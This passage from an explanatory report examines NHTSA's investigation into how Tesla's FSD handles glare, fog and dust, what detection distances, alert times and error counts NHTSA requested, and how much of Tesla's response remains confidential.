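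These statements are publicity rather than a specification, though, and Tesla may have set stricter limits internally. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these two statements and 13 others are accurate, and whether they imply that the system can do more than it can.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility by its effect on the system. It counts airborne particles or light that the car "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights, and a bright light doesn't count if the camera can correct for it. The same low sun could count for one car but not for another with a better camera. The definition is useful for sorting crashes afterwards, but a car can't use it as a limit while driving. It needs a limit it can measure, such as a visibility of 100 metres.

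Glare seems best treated as an input-quality problem. The sun is low on most clear mornings and evenings, so a scope that excluded glare would rule out much of ordinary commuting. But it makes sense for the scope to exclude dense fog and dust, because a car with only cameras can't drive safely when its cameras can't make out the road. In both cases the car has to detect the condition, either to raise its estimate of uncertainty or to hand over to the driver. NHTSA can therefore decide whether the monitor that detects these conditions is defective without deciding whether glare is in scope.

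In its 2024 request, NHTSA wrote that drivers may not know they are responsible for selecting the operational design domain. Drivers have the same responsibility with Autopilot, but they can judge the type of road before switching it on. Glare can start within a second, when the car rounds a bend into the sun. A driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may still see well when glare obscures the camera's view, and so has no reason to suspect a problem unless the car warns them.

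To predict glare, the car could supplement its camera-based monitor by calculating the sun's position from the date, time and GPS location, then checking whether the next stretch of road leads towards the sun. This would cause needless warnings under clouds or trees and couldn't predict fog or dust, but it would work even when the monitor misclassified the image.

### The evidence that would settle the matter

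In its request of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how accurately the system measures the objects' relative speed. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must state the severity each figure applies to, for example as the visibility or the density of the fog.

These distances determine how fast a car can safely go. Suppose FSD can detect a stopped car from 60 metres in a certain fog. At 60 mph, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop, so it would barely stop in time if it braked at once. If the system alerts the driver instead, and the driver takes two seconds to brake, the car hits the obstacle at about 57 mph. For the driver to stop in time, the car could go no faster than about 39 mph.

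Tesla also has to tell NHTSA how long the system takes to recognise a condition that obscures its view, such as fog, once it comes into view, how long it takes to decide whether to stay on, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. At 60 mph, a car reaches a fog bank 150 metres ahead in 5.6 seconds. If the system needs four seconds to recognise the fog and one more second to issue the alert, the driver has 0.6 seconds left before entering it.

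Another request is for a list of the conditions the system can't recognise at all. This may be the hardest to answer, because Tesla can list only the conditions it has tested or thought of. Even an incomplete list would be useful. For example, if Tesla knew that the monitor couldn't recognise thin dust, it would have had reason to tell drivers.

Error counts would be the most direct evidence of how well the monitor works. NHTSA asked for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct non-alarms for two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". As with Ford's emergency braking, a higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed detections. NHTSA also asked about this trade-off for every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused.

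NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test sets contain. The number matters because a monitor that learns from examples can also fail in conditions those examples don't cover.

NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents. The title alone is weak evidence. Tests of the same conditions before and after Tesla removed the radar would be far more informative, and NHTSA asked for those as well.

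Even if Tesla answers NHTSA's request in full, the data might not give a crash rate for poor visibility. NHTSA requested the monthly mileage for FSD and for manual driving, but not the mileage in glare or fog. Without the mileage in those conditions, nobody can calculate whether FSD crashes more or less often in them than people do. NHTSA doesn't need that comparison to judge whether the monitor detects poor visibility and gives drivers enough time to react, but Tesla would need it to show that FSD is safer than a person in poor visibility.

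### The state of the investigation in December 2026

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and false detections. The deadline for the requests on detection distances and alert times did not change. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have closed the case or announced a recall, and Tesla's answers are not public.

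Much of Tesla's technical case may stay confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that they describe how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors. Tesla also claimed confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's case may therefore be stronger than Musk's brief answer to investors suggests, but outsiders can't check it.

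In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November on three more deadly crashes in NHTSA's records and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted files. Nothing yet shows that those crashes happened in poor visibility.

The *Washington Post* sued for access to Tesla safety records. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions qualify as confidential. But the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown that releasing the operational design domain data would cause harm. If released, those data may show whether Tesla considered its system to be within its design conditions when each crash happened.
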